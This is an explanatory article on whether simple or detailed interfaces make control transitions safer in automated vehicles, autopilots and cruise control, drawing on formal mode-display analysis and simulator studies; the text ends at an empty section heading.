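# Simple or detailed interfaces for autonomous systems: which is safer when control changes hands

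## What a control transition is, and what can be simplified

A control transition occurs when a control task, such as steering, speed control or monitoring, passes from one party to another, whether human or machine. Pilots make one when they engage an autopilot. A ship's crew makes one when they move the steering from one console to another, and programmers make one when they pick up a job that a software agent has left half done. Whoever receives control needs to know what they must now do and what the machine is still doing. They learn this mostly from the interface, which consists of the displays, controls and signals that connect person and machine. How much an interface shows and how many controls it offers can therefore affect safety.

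Researchers have studied one kind of transition above all, the takeover, in which a person resumes a task the machine was doing. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels, contains a simple example. A car is driving itself through a motorway traffic jam when it reaches a crash scene that it cannot handle. It signals to the driver, who takes over and steers around the scene. The signal is a takeover request. (SAE's own term is "request to intervene", and regulators write "transition demand".)

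*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and speed for long periods without the driver. When such a car asks the driver to take back control, it must suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. It keeps driving while the request lasts, and if the driver does not resume control, it performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean coming to a stop.

The driver has to understand quickly whether the car or the driver is steering, controlling the speed, and watching the road, and what happens if nobody acts. The car does all three tasks before it requests a takeover, and the driver does them after the takeover. Between the request and the takeover, the car still steers and brakes while the driver has only just looked up.

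A mode is a machine state with a particular set of behaviours and responses to inputs. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the machine is in, what it will do there, and what would change the mode. A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual one, such as letting go of the wheel in the mistaken belief that lane keeping is on. *The road to automated driving* (Martens and van den Beukel, 2013) cites the ship Royal Majesty as a warning. The ship ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 because its satellite antenna had become disconnected and the navigation system was showing where it should have been on its programmed course. The display marked the change of mode with two small letters, which the crew missed.

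Situation awareness is wider than knowing which mode the system is in. It means perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding it, and foreseeing what happens next. A driver can know that the car is in automated mode without knowing that there is a lorry alongside.

### Levels, and what drivers actually do

Two of SAE's levels matter most here. At Level 2 the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must resume driving when asked. The latest edition of the standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), adds to its short description of Level 3 that human driving is needed after an alert "or evident vehicle malfunction", so the driver has to react to some things without a request.

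Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction between the two levels "both highly technical and highly tenuous" and doubt that telling a driver the level number helps at all. They argue that a driver can instead use a list of the car's abilities, such as whether it currently holds its lane and whether it can change lanes or cope with a roundabout.

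SAE itself states another limit of the levels, which is that they describe the role each party is supposed to play. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This makes the levels less useful for studying transitions, because problems tend to come from that neglect.

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) presents a framework based on what people and machines are doing in three tasks: steering, speed control and monitoring. Steering and speed control each have two switches, one for the driver and one for the automation, and in the basic cases exactly one of the two is on. Monitoring is a number, alpha, from 0 (the driver takes in nothing of the road) to 1 (the driver is fully aware of it).

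This gives six driving states. In three of them (manual driving, automated speed only, and automated steering only), the driver still performs at least one control task and so has to monitor fully. In the other three, the automation does both control tasks, and the states differ only in alpha, which is 1, between 0 and 1, or 0. If both switches in a pair are on, the driver and the automation share that task, each with a certain weight, as when a motorised steering wheel nudges the driver back into lane.

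Two people in identical cars can thus be in different states if one is watching the road and the other is looking at a phone. A transition is a move from one state to another. Lu and colleagues use "control transition" only for changes in who controls steering or speed, and treat changes in monitoring separately. A wider definition that covers steering, speed and monitoring works better across different machines, since someone who supervises a software agent may have only monitoring to hand over.

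They then sort control transitions by who starts them, who ends up in control, and whether the change has to happen. This gives six types instead of eight, because automation follows rules rather than preferences, so every transition it starts is mandatory.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | Switching off cruise control on a quiet road |
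| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | Noticing that the automation has failed without a warning |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | Switching on cruise control |
| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | Handing over because of sudden illness |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | A takeover request at a crash scene |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | Emergency braking when the driver does not react |

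Lu and colleagues regard a transition as safer when the party that starts it also ends up in control, because that party is usually prepared. In a takeover request, the machine starts the transition and the human ends up in control, so the machine must first prepare the human. This is sensible, but it makes the second row of the table look safer than it is. A driver who discovers a silent failure because the car is drifting out of its lane has formally started the transition, but is hardly prepared at all.

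That row has become more important because carmakers are moving from Level 3 to "Level 2+", which may let drivers take their hands off the wheel but leaves them responsible for watching. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. In a Level 2+ car, the driver cannot count on a request before every takeover.

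The framework also leaves out attempted transitions that fail. Lu and colleagues exclude them deliberately to avoid arguments over intent. This is a gap when judging an interface, because a display should prevent drivers from believing that a takeover has happened when it has not.

### Why supervisors resume control badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the underlying problem before cars had any of this equipment. It dealt mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to automate the job away. They automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. Automation has made the operator worse at both tasks.

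Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of timing and of how far to move a control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, who cannot easily tell whether the oscillation comes from the fault or from clumsy corrections. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often.

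The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the process. Someone in active control has a set of predictions and partly made decisions about what comes next, and these take time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information to go on.

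She cites vigilance research that found even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the machine can no longer compensate. Takeovers happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has less skill and a heavier workload.

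This argument comes from industrial experience, and some parts of it apply to cars better than others. Someone who drives every day does not forget how to brake during twenty minutes of automated motorway driving. But drivers do lack a current picture of the situation when they take over, and this is a more serious problem for them than for industrial operators because no motorist gets a quarter of an hour to settle in. A display cannot restore a faded skill, but it can supply or withhold some of that picture.

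Bainbridge wrote that operators will not watch a screen if failure is very unlikely, and that a mass of flashing red lights confuses them, so she did not recommend simply showing them more. Her remedies depended on the process. If the process can be stopped cheaply, it should stop automatically. If it has to keep going, like an aircraft in the air, and fails slowly enough, a well-practised human may stabilise it. For failures that unfold within seconds, she accepted only an automatic response. The choice depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first signal and the moment when it is too late to act.

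### Four kinds of simplification

Designers who set out to make all this simpler may be changing the machine, the display, the controls or the messages.

A manufacturer can simplify the machine itself by removing modes. Some cars have one setting that controls speed and another that also steers. If the manufacturer offers only the combined setting, on or off, drivers can't mistake one setting for the other, but they lose the option of speed control alone on roads where the lane markings are poor. Martens and van den Beukel describe a case where removing a mode would help. A system for traffic jams switches itself off as the car speeds up, and a similar but not identical system for faster roads may or may not be available at that point.

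Hiding states leaves the machine unchanged but shows less of its inner state. For example, in two of the cars whose dashboards Carsten and Martens examined, the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a small steering-wheel symbol was coloured when steering assistance was working and turned grey when it was on but not working properly. Other makes also drew the lane edges and changed their colour when the car could no longer detect them. Carsten and Martens thought the change to grey was far too subtle, because a driver watching the road, as Level 2 requires, would notice it only by chance.

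They were also dissatisfied with the fullest display, Tesla's animated view of the surrounding traffic. It drew the driver's eyes away from the road, and it showed what the car had detected but not what it had missed, which a driver who may have to intervene needs to know. Every display leaves something out, so together with the manual it gives the operator a simplified account of the machine, called a user model. There are formal ways to test whether this model still lets the operator predict what the machine will do.

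Merging controls means replacing several controls or steps with fewer, often on a screen, such as when a car's touchscreen replaces a row of heating and radio knobs. The dashboard looks cleaner, but merging controls can also add modes. If the same area of the screen sets the temperature on one page and the radio volume on another, the effect of touching it depends on which page is open.

Shortening messages means putting less information into a warning, request or report. For example, the engine warning lamp shows the same amber light for a loose fuel cap and a serious fault. A takeover request can be just a beep, or it can include a message to the driver that the lane markings have disappeared.

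We can't say whether simpler is safer until we specify which of these kinds we mean. Two cars could have the same dashboard, with a single lamp that lights up when the automation is on. The first car has only two modes, on and off, and the lamp shows which one is active. The second has five, and the lamp lights up for four of them, including one in which the car no longer steers. A driver would call both interfaces simple, but the second car's driver has much more to know and can't learn it from the lamp. Evidence that drivers do well in the first car therefore doesn't support the second car's design.

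### How researchers measure the risk

Four measures recur in this field, and each can make an interface look better than it is.

Takeover time usually runs from the takeover request to the driver's first action on the wheel or pedals. It measures only how fast the driver moved, and a driver can grab the wheel at once without understanding the situation. It also can't be measured without a request, so it doesn't cover failures that a Level 2 driver has to notice without a warning from the system.

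Takeover quality is how well the person controls the vehicle after resuming. Lu and colleagues list the usual indicators as the share of drivers who crash and the strongest sideways and lengthwise acceleration. These come closer to measuring safety, but they depend heavily on the scenario, because hard braking is a bad sign on an empty road and the right response to a stationary car. Lu and colleagues warn more generally that results depend on the particular automation, the traffic and the instructions to participants, and that experimenters were often unclear about what drivers were doing before the takeover request.

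Mode errors relate most directly to the interface, but they are hard to count because an observer has to know what the person believed. Many errors have no consequence and leave no trace, and a person with a mistaken belief may do the right thing by luck. Counting wrong actions also misses drivers who do nothing because the car seems to be handling the situation.

Crashes are rare and have several causes at once. Investigators also need to establish who was in control at the time, which is why UN Regulation No. 157 provides for an on-board recorder of the interactions between system and driver. Level 3 cars have been on sale only in small numbers, so there is not yet enough crash data to tell whether one interface is safer than another. Much of the evidence on their takeovers comes from driving simulators, where a mistake has no consequences for the driver.

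## How far a display can be simplified before it misleads

A display can hide most of a machine's inner workings without causing harm. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, show this with an imaginary machine that has two hidden conditions. One determines whether the machine passes through a dangerous state on the way to its goal, such as one that deploys an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight, so the operator has to see that condition. The other only determines whether the machine passes through a harmless intermediate state, so the display and the manual can both leave it out.

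Asaf Degani, then at NASA, and Michael Heymann, of the Technion in Israel, turned this kind of sorting into a method in *Formal analysis and automatic generation of user interfaces* (2007). The method describes a machine as a list of states and rules such as "if the pilot presses this button in this state, the machine goes to that one". It suits autopilots because more than 80 percent of the code in modern flight control systems is logical statements. The user model is a smaller list of the same kind. The designers also list the operator's tasks and, most importantly, the states the operator must be able to tell apart.

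An interface must be correct and succinct. It is correct if an operator who follows it always knows which of the relevant modes the machine is in and where the next action will lead. It is succinct if it shows nothing the operator could do without. The limit of simplification is therefore the smallest display that is still correct.

### Three ways for a display to be wrong

To test a display, the analyst runs the user model alongside the machine, applying each event to both, and lists every combination of internal state and displayed mode that can occur. Heymann and Degani look for three kinds of faulty combination.

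In an error state, the display shows one mode while the machine is in another, such as when a gearbox display shows High but the gearbox is in Medium.

In a restricting state, the operator can trigger a change that the user model does not contain. This can happen with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a gap to the car ahead. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* (Eom and Lee, 2015) describes common systems in which pressing the accelerator overrides the automation until the driver lets go. If the display keeps showing "active" while the driver controls the speed, the user model does not include this change of control.

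In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine will not make. For example, pressing resume on the same cruise control restarts the system if the driver cancelled it by braking, but does nothing if the driver has only just switched it on and not yet set a speed. Some displays show "standby" in both cases. A driver who presses the button and believes the system is active may wait for it to brake when another car cuts in.

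### A gearbox with eight states

The main worked example in the 2007 paper is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states in three groups: Low, Medium and High. The driver changes group by pushing or pulling a lever, and the transmission shifts by itself within each group. The driver has to know which group the transmission is in and which one the next lever movement will lead to.

The table below gives one set of lever connections that produces the paper's results. The connections are illustrative, but the numbers of states, pairs and modes come from Heymann and Degani. Each automatic shift has its own trigger, which a display may or may not register.

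| Internal state | Driver pushes the lever | Driver pulls the lever |
|---|---|---|
| low-1 | medium-1 | blocked |
| low-2 | medium-1 | blocked |
| low-3 | high-1 | blocked |
| medium-1 | high-1 | low-1 |
| medium-2 | high-1 | low-3 |
| high-1, high-2, high-3 | blocked | medium-2 |

A display with three modes, one for each group, doesn't let the driver predict what even the first push will do. It reads Low for low-1, low-2 and low-3, but a push leads to Medium from low-1 or low-2 and to High from low-3.

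The natural repair is to split Low into two modes, Low A (low-1 and low-2) and Low B (low-3). This four-mode display shows the driver where a push from Low will lead, but it can still be wrong after a few moves. The user model needs a rule for what happens when the driver pulls the lever in Medium. Suppose the rule is that the display goes to Low B. The driver starts in low-1 with the display on Low A and pushes. The gearbox moves to medium-1, and the display correctly reads Medium. When the driver pulls, the gearbox returns to low-1 but the display changes to Low B, which is still the right group. When the driver pushes again, the gearbox moves to medium-1 while the display changes to High, which is an error state.

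The opposite rule, under which the display goes from Medium to Low A, also misleads the driver. Pulling the lever in medium-2 shifts the gearbox to low-3, and the next push shifts it to High while the display shows Medium.

A display that read the gearbox directly would correct itself after each pull, so the false reading would never appear. But a driver in Medium still couldn't tell which kind of Low a pull would lead to, and would have to look again before pushing. The formal criterion rules this out, because it requires that the same action in the same displayed mode always lead to the same next mode. This requirement is strict, and a driver with time for a second glance may manage well enough without it.

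### Finding the smallest correct display

Heymann and Degani replace the slow process of guessing at repairs and testing each one with an algorithm that starts from the full machine and merges states wherever it safely can. Eight states form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). For each pair, the algorithm checks whether a driver could treat the two states as one.

Write δ(p, e) for the state that follows state p when event e occurs. Two states p and q are compatible if they meet three conditions:

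- p and q belong to the same group, so the driver's tasks do not require telling them apart.
- The same user actions are available in p and in q.
- For every event e that can occur in both, δ(p, e) and δ(q, e) are themselves compatible.

The last condition refers back to the definition, so the algorithm works by elimination. It first removes the pairs that plainly fail. It then removes every pair from which some event leads to a pair already removed, and repeats this step until it finds no more to remove.

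| Pairs | Number | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| States from different groups | 21 | Incompatible | The driver must tell the groups apart |
| low-3 with low-1 or low-2 | 2 | Incompatible | A push leads to High from low-3 and to Medium from the others |
| medium-1 with medium-2 | 1 | Incompatible | A pull leads to low-1 or to low-3, which are incompatible |
| low-1 with low-2 | 1 | Compatible | A push leads to medium-1 from both |
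| high-1, high-2 and high-3 with one another | 3 | Compatible | A pull leads to medium-2 from all of them |

The first pass does not separate the two Medium states, because pulling the lever leads from both of them to some form of Low. The algorithm separates them only after it has separated low-1 from low-3. A designer who looked at Medium alone would see no reason to split it, because the difference appears only two lever movements later.

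Merging the compatible states leaves five modes: one for low-1 and low-2, one for low-3, one for each Medium state, and one for all of High. The display must show the automatic shifts between low-2 and low-3 and between medium-1 and medium-2, but it can omit the other automatic shifts. A display with fewer than five modes misleads the driver, and any additional modes give information the driver doesn't need.

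When different states of a machine react to different automatic events, there can be several smallest displays. One state may be compatible with each of two others that are incompatible with each other, so it can be merged with either but not both. The designer then has to choose between the resulting displays.

Much of the display's complexity in this example comes from one odd connection in the gearbox. If a push from low-3 led to medium-1, as it does from the other Low states, the algorithm could merge each group into a single mode, and three modes would be enough.

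### An altitude that no display shows

The same analysis exposed a fault in the autopilot of a modern airliner. A pilot who wants to climb from 5,000 to 9,000 feet enters 9,000 in the altitude window and engages a climb mode, such as one that holds a given vertical speed. Before the aircraft reaches the target, at 7,000 feet in Degani and Heymann's example, the autopilot automatically switches to a mode called Capture, which flattens the climb into a smooth curve that ends at 9,000 feet.

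Suppose air traffic control assigns a new altitude while the aircraft is climbing through 8,500 feet. If the pilot enters 8,000, the aircraft descends to 8,000 and levels off. If the pilot enters 6,000, it keeps climbing at its current vertical speed and won't level off at any altitude. Pilots call this "kill the capture". The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which Capture began.

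That starting altitude varies with the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration, and no display shows it. The 2007 paper gives a clearer version of the problem, in which an aircraft is climbing through 9,000 feet in Capture mode when the pilot enters 8,000. The aircraft descends to 8,000 if Capture began at, say, 7,500 feet, but keeps climbing without limit if it began at 8,500. The pilot sees the same instruments and makes the same entry in both cases.

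A crew reported such an event to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects pilots' accounts of incidents. They were climbing to 27,000 feet and had just left 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The autopilot was already in Capture when the first officer entered the new altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed, and they started down only after the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. At that rate, the climb from 26,500 feet would have taken more than six minutes.

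According to Degani and Heymann, some pilots blame this behaviour on their own inattention. Others log a malfunction and ask a mechanic to repair the autopilot, which then passes every check because it is working as designed.

### What training can repair

Degani and Heymann conclude that such problems "cannot be sufficiently resolved with further training", better situation awareness or revised manuals. This is a strong claim, since training is what an airline can change most easily.

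Their argument separates what the pilot knows from what the interface shows. When they wrote, the user model was inadequate because the capture rule appeared neither in the manual nor in ground school, and hardly any pilot knew it. An airline could teach the rule, but the result depends on the starting altitude, and a pilot needs to know that altitude to apply the rule. The display does not keep the number, so the pilot would have to be looking at the altitude scale at the moment the autopilot changes mode.

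This claim is right about prediction, because no manual can contain a value that changes on every flight. But the starting altitude, if displayed, would also mean nothing to pilots who had never heard of the rule, so the display and the user model have to be adequate together.

The claim goes too far when applied to accidents, because training can also change what the pilot does. An airline could teach crews to treat any new altitude entered during Capture as one the autopilot may not follow, to command the descent directly, and to watch the altimeter until the aircraft responds. The crew would then need only to notice the outcome rather than predict it, and the instruments show enough for that, since the crew in the incident could have seen their altitude at any time.

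But this remedy depends on operators remembering a rare exception at a busy moment, and Bainbridge's argument about unused knowledge gives reason to doubt that they will. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review Denis Javaux's method for imitating this forgetting. Javaux starts with a model of everything the operator needs to know and lets the rarely used parts fade. For one autopilot, the faded model led to mode confusion under unusual conditions. Training can make the surprise rarer, but it can't provide the guarantee that a correct display would.

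Degani and Heymann suggest displaying the starting altitude, which would require the pilot to make a comparison, or adding an indicator that shows whether the autopilot will capture the new altitude. The indicator carries less information and is easier to use. An engineer could also change the autopilot so that it handles every new altitude the same way.

### Full-control mental models

Sébastien Combéfis, Charles Pecheur and others at the Université catholique de Louvain looked for the smallest mental model, or understanding of the machine, that lets an operator use it without surprises. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, by Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, calls the required relation between mental model and machine "full control" and applies it to a realistic model of an autopilot.

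The definition sorts events into commands, which the operator gives; observations, which the machine produces and the operator can perceive; and internal events, which nobody sees. Take any sequence of commands and observations that both the machine and the mental model can follow, and let it bring the machine to state s and the model to state m. Full control requires that

- the commands available in m are exactly those available in s, and
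- the observations that m allows include all those that s can produce.

The conditions are unequal because expecting an alarm that never sounds does little harm, but operators who are wrong about which commands work will try something that fails (as in the augmenting state) or do something they didn't know was possible (as in the restricting state).

This algorithm uses what the operator can do to derive which states the operator must distinguish, whereas Heymann and Degani's needs the designer to specify them in advance. In the gearbox above, it produces the same five modes, because the lever can only go up in Low, can go both ways in Medium, and can only go down in High.

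If the gearbox makes its automatic shifts without signaling them to the driver, a driver who starts in low-1 and pushes may arrive in Medium, where another push is possible, or in High, where it isn't. The driver can't tell which from anything they have perceived, so no mental model, however detailed, gives full control of that gearbox. In his doctoral thesis, *A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis (2013) identified the property a machine must have for a full-control model to exist. If a machine lacks that property, rewriting the manual won't help, and the designer has to change the machine or make more of it visible.

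Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2011), in *A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction*, built the analysis into a software-checking tool and used it to generate mental models, manuals and recovery procedures, with a medical device as one of their examples. But Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis (2017), in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, write that a full-control model represents the understanding of a perfect operator and gives no information about how a real one should acquire it. They studied how to teach such a model in parts.

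### Where the proof stops

The main advantage of these methods is that they cover every case. In one study that Bolton and colleagues review, José Campos and Michael Harrison examined a pump that delivers medicine into a vein. Three messages on the top line of its screen indicated delivery. The researchers used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a model can reach, to test whether one of these messages appeared when, and only when, the pump was delivering. The search found a function key that replaced the line with a different message while the medicine kept flowing, which testers pressing buttons might have taken a long time to discover.

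However, a proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. The methods assume that a given event in a given state always has the same result. A gearbox can meet this condition, but a car that steers by camera meets it only if the designers treat every way its perception can fail, such as the camera losing the lane edge, as a separate event.

Heymann and Degani's method also depends on the list of tasks the designers give it. In the car whose single lamp stays lit even in a mode where the car no longer steers, the lamp may pass the test if the list says the driver must know whether the automation is on, but it fails if the list says the driver must know who is steering. The algorithm can't determine which list is right. The right list is particularly hard to know beforehand for a takeover, because the driver may need to distinguish states that never mattered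 while the automation was working.

Size also limits which systems researchers can check, because each independent part multiplies the number of states. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 combinations. In 2013, Bolton and colleagues put the limit for continuous quantities, such as speed or altitude, at about half a dozen in one model. Researchers have therefore mostly checked small or heavily simplified systems.

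A real person's mental model may not resemble a list of states. Bolton and colleagues cite the design researcher Donald Norman, who described mental models as incomplete, unstable and hard for people to run through in their heads. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate mental model from an operator as an open challenge.

Operators also sometimes miss what even a correct display shows. The criteria don't account for how much time the operator has, so a display that requires the pilot to compare two altitudes is formally correct whether the pilot has six minutes or two seconds. Bolton and colleagues found little or no work on how to derive timing, workload or situation awareness from a formal analysis. These matter most in a takeover, so checking a display for correctness can show that it is bad for takeovers but not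 that it is good.

### Adding the driver to the model

One response is to model people's behaviour as well as the display. Bolton and colleagues describe such an analysis of a car with ordinary cruise control on a road with a merging lane followed by a traffic light. The model driver could hold a chosen speed, avoid merging traffic and respond to the light. The researchers asked whether the car could ever be moving at the junction while the light was red.

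A driver could set the cruise control, then accelerate to get ahead of a merging car and stay at the higher speed. On seeing a red light, the driver lifts off the accelerator and the car slows, as it would in manual driving. But it slows only to the cruise speed, which it then holds through the junction. Each step is reasonable, and the car does what its designers intended. The driver took back control of the speed with the pedal, then unintentionally returned it to the automation by lifting off.

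Later researchers modelled the driver's psychology in more detail. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) combined vehicle models with experimentally supported cognitive models, and expressed both in the programming language C so that engineers could use an existing checker. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) started from a simulated driver whose control and lane-change decisions follow a general theory of human cognition. It turned this driver into a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A checker can then calculate how likely a bad outcome is, which makes more sense for human behaviour than checking only whether the outcome is possible. Size is again a problem, because the number of states grows exponentially as the road is divided into finer cells.

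The analysis has also been applied to an electric wheelchair. Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, whose work Bolton and colleagues review, modelled what the user knows about reaching a goal and searched for states in which the control system would block the user from reaching it. They found several potential mode confusions.

### Forty drivers and a correct display

In *Automated driving aids* (2013), Heymann and Degani applied their approach to cars by formally modelling adaptive cruise control, a version of it that can stop and restart the car, and lane centring. They did not test the resulting displays on drivers, but Eom and Lee ran such a test for adaptive cruise control.

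Eom and Lee's cruise control had six internal states. In "armed" it was on but had no set speed, in "cancelled" it remembered one, and in "override" the driver was pressing the accelerator. Two more states held the speed or the gap to the car ahead, and the last was off. The baseline, a four-mode display of a type that major carmakers use, was incorrect because it showed override as "active". Eom and Lee produced two correct designs. One left the machine unchanged and gave override its own mode, which made five modes. The other removed the armed and override states from the machine, which left three modes.

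Forty licensed drivers with little experience of cruise control drove all three versions in a simulator that steered for them. After each of ten events, such as a car cutting in, the experimenter paused the drive, covered the instruments and asked which mode the system was in. The experimenter then uncovered them and asked again.

| Display | Formally correct | Wrong answers, instruments covered | Wrong answers, instruments visible | Overall |
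|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four modes, original machine | No | 16.5% | 8.2% | 12% |
| Five modes, original machine | Yes | 16.5% | 10% | 13% |
| Three modes, simplified machine | Yes | 4.5% | 1% | 3% |

The correct five-mode display did no better than the faulty one. Eom and Lee point out that the fault had caused few mistakes, so removing it could not help much. Drivers mostly had trouble telling armed from cancelled, which both displays separated correctly. With five modes, drivers mistook armed for cancelled more often when they could see the instruments (26% of cases) than when the instruments were covered (11%). Eom and Lee attribute this to the colours of the text, orange for one mode and red for the other, and to drivers not understanding what the set speed on the display implied.

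Only the five-mode display required drivers to tell override from active, but this put it at almost no disadvantage in the scoring. Of the 106 wrong answers with five modes, only six confused the two.

The same check shrinks the three-mode design's lead. If answers given with the five-mode display count as wrong only when they confuse off, active and everything in between, the five-mode error rate falls from 13% to 5%. Most of the three-mode design's lead therefore comes from confusions that could no longer occur, and only a small part from drivers being better at telling whether the cruise control was working. Eliminating those confusions is still a real gain here, because the system itself no longer had the states that drivers had mixed up. The drawback is that pressing the accelerator now cancels the system, and the driver has to switch it back on. If Eom and Lee had merged the same states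 only on the display, the scores might have looked almost as good, but the resume button would still have worked in one hidden state and done nothing in another.

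## Removing modes compared with hiding them

The drivers in Eom and Lee's simulator had a reason to study the display, because the experimenter kept asking them about it. On a real journey, the operator has to check the display unprompted, understand what it shows and work out what that implies. Airline pilots are a good test of whether people do this, because checking displays is part of their training and their job.

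### Airline pilots and the mode display

An airliner's active autopilot modes appear as short codes along the top of the primary flight display, the screen in front of each pilot that also shows speed, altitude and attitude (how the aircraft is tilted relative to the horizon). Speed, direction and vertical path have separate codes, and the automation can change modes without any action by the pilot.

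Around 2000, researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recorded how pilots use these codes (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*). Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. They used real airline checklists and took instructions from a controller in another location, while the second pilot acted as an experimenter. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and afterwards tested their understanding of the automation.

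Some of the events were ordinary situations that the automation handles awkwardly. For example, the pilots had to enter a new cruising altitude, which switched the autopilot to a mode that would not start the descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Other events were artificial. Three times during the flight, the experimenters displayed a code that made no sense at that stage, without changing how the aircraft flew.

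Nadine Sarter, one of the researchers, later reviewed the results alongside other eye-tracking work in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (2024). She reports that the pilots looked at the mode codes for an average of 2.5% of the time. Their glances lasted 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same screen. Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked directly at each false code, but only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed that a code was wrong.

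In total, pilots looked at a false code at least 30 times and detected that it was false once. The eight to ten pilots who missed each code entirely might have noticed a brighter or better placed one, but that would have done little for the others, who looked at the code and carried on.

The result is less alarming than it sounds because the false codes had no effect on the flight, so a pilot who checked the speed, altitude and attitude would have found nothing wrong. The pilots also lacked a normal colleague to cross-check the display. In a NASA simulator study that Sarter reviews, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the codes for about 12% of the flight. The pilot flying looked at them every 9.5 seconds on average, and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds.

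Pilots can't rely on the flight instruments alone. After a change of cruising altitude, the aircraft flies level at the right height and speed whether or not it will descend on time. The instruments start to look wrong only after it has passed the point where it should have started down. Until then, the mode code is the main warning, and it helps only a pilot who knows what that mode does at the end of the cruise.

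Sarter concludes from the studies as a whole that pilots check most mode changes within 10 seconds and tend to miss those they haven't checked within 20. In one study, pilots never looked at the display after 40% of the changes.

Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) argue in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* that monitoring means comparing an indication with the value one expects. A pilot with no firm expectation about the mode has nothing to compare the displayed code with, which could explain why pilots look at it without noticing what it shows. They also found no simple rule for where pilots should look. In one experiment, the pilots who flew a manual approach best had spent more time than the others looking at the attitude display. In another, the pilots who continued a landing they should have abandoned had spent more time looking at it.

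Hiding modes moves part of the problem from the display to the pilot's knowledge. In a 2000 presentation, Mumaw described pilots who had learned a limited set of procedures for the automation but had no framework for reasoning about it. Airline courses taught them how to operate the modes but left out much of why and when to use them. He wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model, which is hard to provide if the machine has many modes with exceptions.

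### Why mode displays stay simple

Designers could respond by showing more on the display. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) reviewed what designers had tried. Their search found 1,051 publications since 2011, and they analysed 103 of them: 45 on aviation, 42 on automated driving and 16 on robots.

Most of the interfaces stated the mode in words, often with an icon, but they had no common vocabulary. Many of the papers called existing displays too simple. Designers had made them for machines with few modes and had not expanded them as the machines grew more capable. According to one aviation paper, the number of operating modes had risen to 20 while the way they were announced had hardly changed. Another criticised the three- or four-letter mode codes because pilots have to remember what each one means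 for the flight.

Any extra cue about the mode can confuse pilots who already face several screens. Sounds are less effective in a noisy cockpit, and pilots rejected them as the main cue. Vibration gets attention, but people soon find it annoying because it is imprecise. In one study, vibration through the steering wheel made drivers respond worse. Even a sound combined with a dashboard symbol didn't communicate a car's mode well enough.

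Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that mode displays are often too simple for the machine they describe, but hard to extend without overloading the user. The researchers suggest that a system could predict when a person is likely to be confused and prevent some conflicts, so the display would need to show less. This would require detailed models of what users do and believe, which are difficult to build, especially for mixed traffic.

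The evidence that interfaces are too simple is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Researchers who propose a new interface have a reason to criticise the old one. The review also found no direct way to measure whether someone knows the current mode. Researchers used questionnaires, reactions to mode changes and eye tracking, and the 747 study shows how misleading eye tracking alone can be. Most experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. The review found only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

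### A minimal and a fuller display in the same car

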